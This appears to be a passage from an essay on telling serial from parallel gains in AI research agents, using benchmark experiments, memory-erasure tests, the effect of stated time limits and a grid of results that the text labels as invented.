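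Suppose such a system writes 1,000 programs in 50 generations of 20. The search has a depth of 50, because each generation depends on the one before. An experimenter who calls this parallel compute, because 20 programs are in progress at any time, will conclude that parallel compute works very well and that the system fails the diagnostic. It is more informative to report the depth and the total work separately, and then repeat the search with the same total work but no sharing between programs.

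Gideoni and colleagues ran something close to this experiment on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method. In one method, the model wrote programs independently and the best one was kept. In another, the model saw a random selection of working programs from the previous generation. The second method did better on four problems, independent sampling did better on two, and they tied on three. Independent sampling also matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more elaborate evolutionary system, on four of the nine. Improving programs over generations evidently added little on these problems, though the experiment included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

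Reformulating a problem made a bigger difference. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one of the nine problems so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods improved their result from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better). AlphaEvolve had only reduced the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. People chose the new formulation, so the search curves don't show whether a model could have found it.

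The same difficulty arises when agents pass notes to one another and when a single agent's context fills up. Once a summary replaces the older text, the run becomes a series of shorter runs linked by summaries. *EdgeBench* compared Claude Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve, although both versions could save files. Summaries and files preserved enough for the version with the smaller window to keep improving, but they didn't fully replace the original text.

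Some models may also run several lines of thought at once and merge them before answering, as Rybin suspects of OpenAI's Pro models. If the developer doesn't disclose this, a user can measure how results improve with total compute but can't draw separate serial and parallel curves.

### A grid of lengths and numbers

The most direct control is to vary the length and number of attempts independently. The table gives invented results for a set of research problems that are all equally hard for the model, with a checker that recognises every success. Each entry is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

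| Tokens per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% |
| 4 million | 2% | 7.8% | 28% | – |
| 16 million | 12% | 40% | – | – |
| 64 million | 40% | – | – | – |

The column for single attempts looks impressive on its own. Success rises from 0.2% to 40%, and each fourfold increase in length adds more than the last. Using 64 million tokens for one long attempt also solves more of the problems (40%) than splitting them across 64 attempts (12%).

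However, the results stop improving partway along the diagonal between those corners, where every entry uses 64 million tokens. From many short attempts to one long one, they are 12%, 28%, 40% and 40%. Lengthening an attempt from 4 to 16 million tokens helps more than making extra attempts, but lengthening it from 16 to 64 million helps no more than starting again three times. The model seems to build on its own work for about 16 million tokens and then gain only what fresh starts would give it. The multiple of compute that one-million-token attempts need to match a longer one is 2.5 at a length of 4 million and 4 at both 16 and 64 million, so the model fails the second condition at the largest budget.

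The diagonal could also flatten because these problems never need more than 16 million tokens of connected work. The experimenter can test this by repeating the grid with harder problems. If the diagonal keeps rising beyond 16 million tokens, the first set of problems was too short. If it still flattens there, the limit is probably in the model.

Suppose instead that a single 64-million-token attempt had solved 70% of the original problems. Matching it would take between nine and ten attempts of 16 million tokens, or about 600 attempts of 1 million. The multiple would then have risen from 4 to 9.4. Ruthenis was looking for this pattern, but careful execution could still explain it.

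Three published experiments cover part of such a grid. Hasan and colleagues divided eight blocks among one, two, four or eight attempts. Muse Spark 1.2 solved 77 of 171 cases with two attempts of four blocks and 93 with four attempts of two, so it did worse with fewer, longer attempts. This may be partly because it often stopped too soon. In 38 of its 171 single long runs, it stopped early because it found no gap in its proof, although it had never produced a correct one.

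The other two experiments found a serial advantage. In *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 on 17 tasks in one 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. The continuous run was also ahead at smaller total budgets. On five of the *OWE-Bench* tasks, Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length ones, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The full run scored 5.7 points higher when the agent chose between the shorter runs by their results on the provided examples. It was still 3.4 points ahead when the choice was based on the hidden scores, so poor selection explains only part of the gap. These leads are measured in points, so they don't show whether the multiple of compute that separate attempts need to match a single run grows as that run gets longer. To test that, an experimenter would have to add separate attempts until they matched the single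 run, and repeat this for runs of several lengths.

### Erasing the agent's memory

The two-hour runs in *EdgeBench* started with nothing, so they lacked both the agent's earlier work and whatever it had learned. Keeping earlier work helps even an agent that picks improvements at random, but a researcher should also benefit from remembering what failed and why.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, separated them by erasing only the memory. About halfway through a run, they gave a fresh copy of the agent the current solution, with the notes and code comments deleted. They then compared the next version it saved with the next version from the agent that kept its memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, memory raised the average score for six of seven models. The gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best overall results, to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi-K2.7-Code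 scored 0.013 lower with its memory.

Memory of the run was therefore useful to most of these agents, as the diagnostic assumes, but less useful to the strongest one. A strong model may work out what to try next from the solution alone. Li and colleagues tested only one step because an agent that continues for longer can rediscover what it lost, but the benefit of remembering a failed approach may appear only many steps later.

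In the hypothetical grid, the experimenter could repeat the run that solved 70% of the problems, clearing the agent's memory every 16 million tokens but keeping its files. If the result stayed at 70%, the files would be carrying the progress forward. If it fell to 40%, the original run's gain over four fresh starts would have depended on the agent's memory.

### Separate runs and stated limits

The time an agent expects to have can change how it works, so METR recommends telling agents and people their budget. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design the aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit, although 38 of its 48 runs under that limit finished within four hours. No run reached its limit, and with the four-hour limit Opus often stopped after about an hour.

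This complicates the comparison between one full run and two half-length ones. The full run won by 7 to 8 points on the aircraft, one of the five tasks. For Opus, much of that lead may have come from the limit stated in the prompt rather than from building on four hours of work. Experimenters can reduce the problem by comparing runs by the number of tokens they actually used. Results are also easier to interpret when an agent keeps the same pace whatever the limit. GLM-5.3, for example, worked for as long and scored as well on the aircraft whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

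Separate runs at each limit are still better than points from a single run. Cole and colleagues used eight limits, from 1/128 of the full time upwards. GPT-6 Astra gained about 5 points from each doubling. Claude Fable 5.2 trailed it at the short limits, drew level at a quarter of the full time and finished 10 points ahead. A comparison at any single limit, or a test that ended after an hour, would not have shown this change.

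### Reading the transcripts

When the curves suggest a serial advantage, a transcript can help explain it. In one *EdgeBench* run, GPT-5.5 tried to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions, and 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Judging by these counts alone, the run could have been sampling with a 12% success rate.

According to the record of the run, the agent's search was more directed. When broad changes stopped helping, the agent used the scores for separate parts of the task to find the weakest one, the speed and separation of the two colliding objects. Over about an hour it made 17 submissions aimed mainly at that part, whose score rose from 64.2 to 89.0. It then left that part alone and worked on the remaining errors. An agent making isolated attempts could not have divided the problem up this way. But the task's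 designers had already done much of the diagnosis by choosing the parts and scoring each one.

Readers can also examine the solutions a run produced. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 classify 252 solutions, the best of three attempts by each model at each task, and checked by hand every solution it considered a new approach. Only three qualified as new. Most of the others adapted or combined established techniques, as a system relying on a large library of templates would. The review covered only agents' solutions, though, and many good human solutions to the same tasks would probably not qualify as new either.
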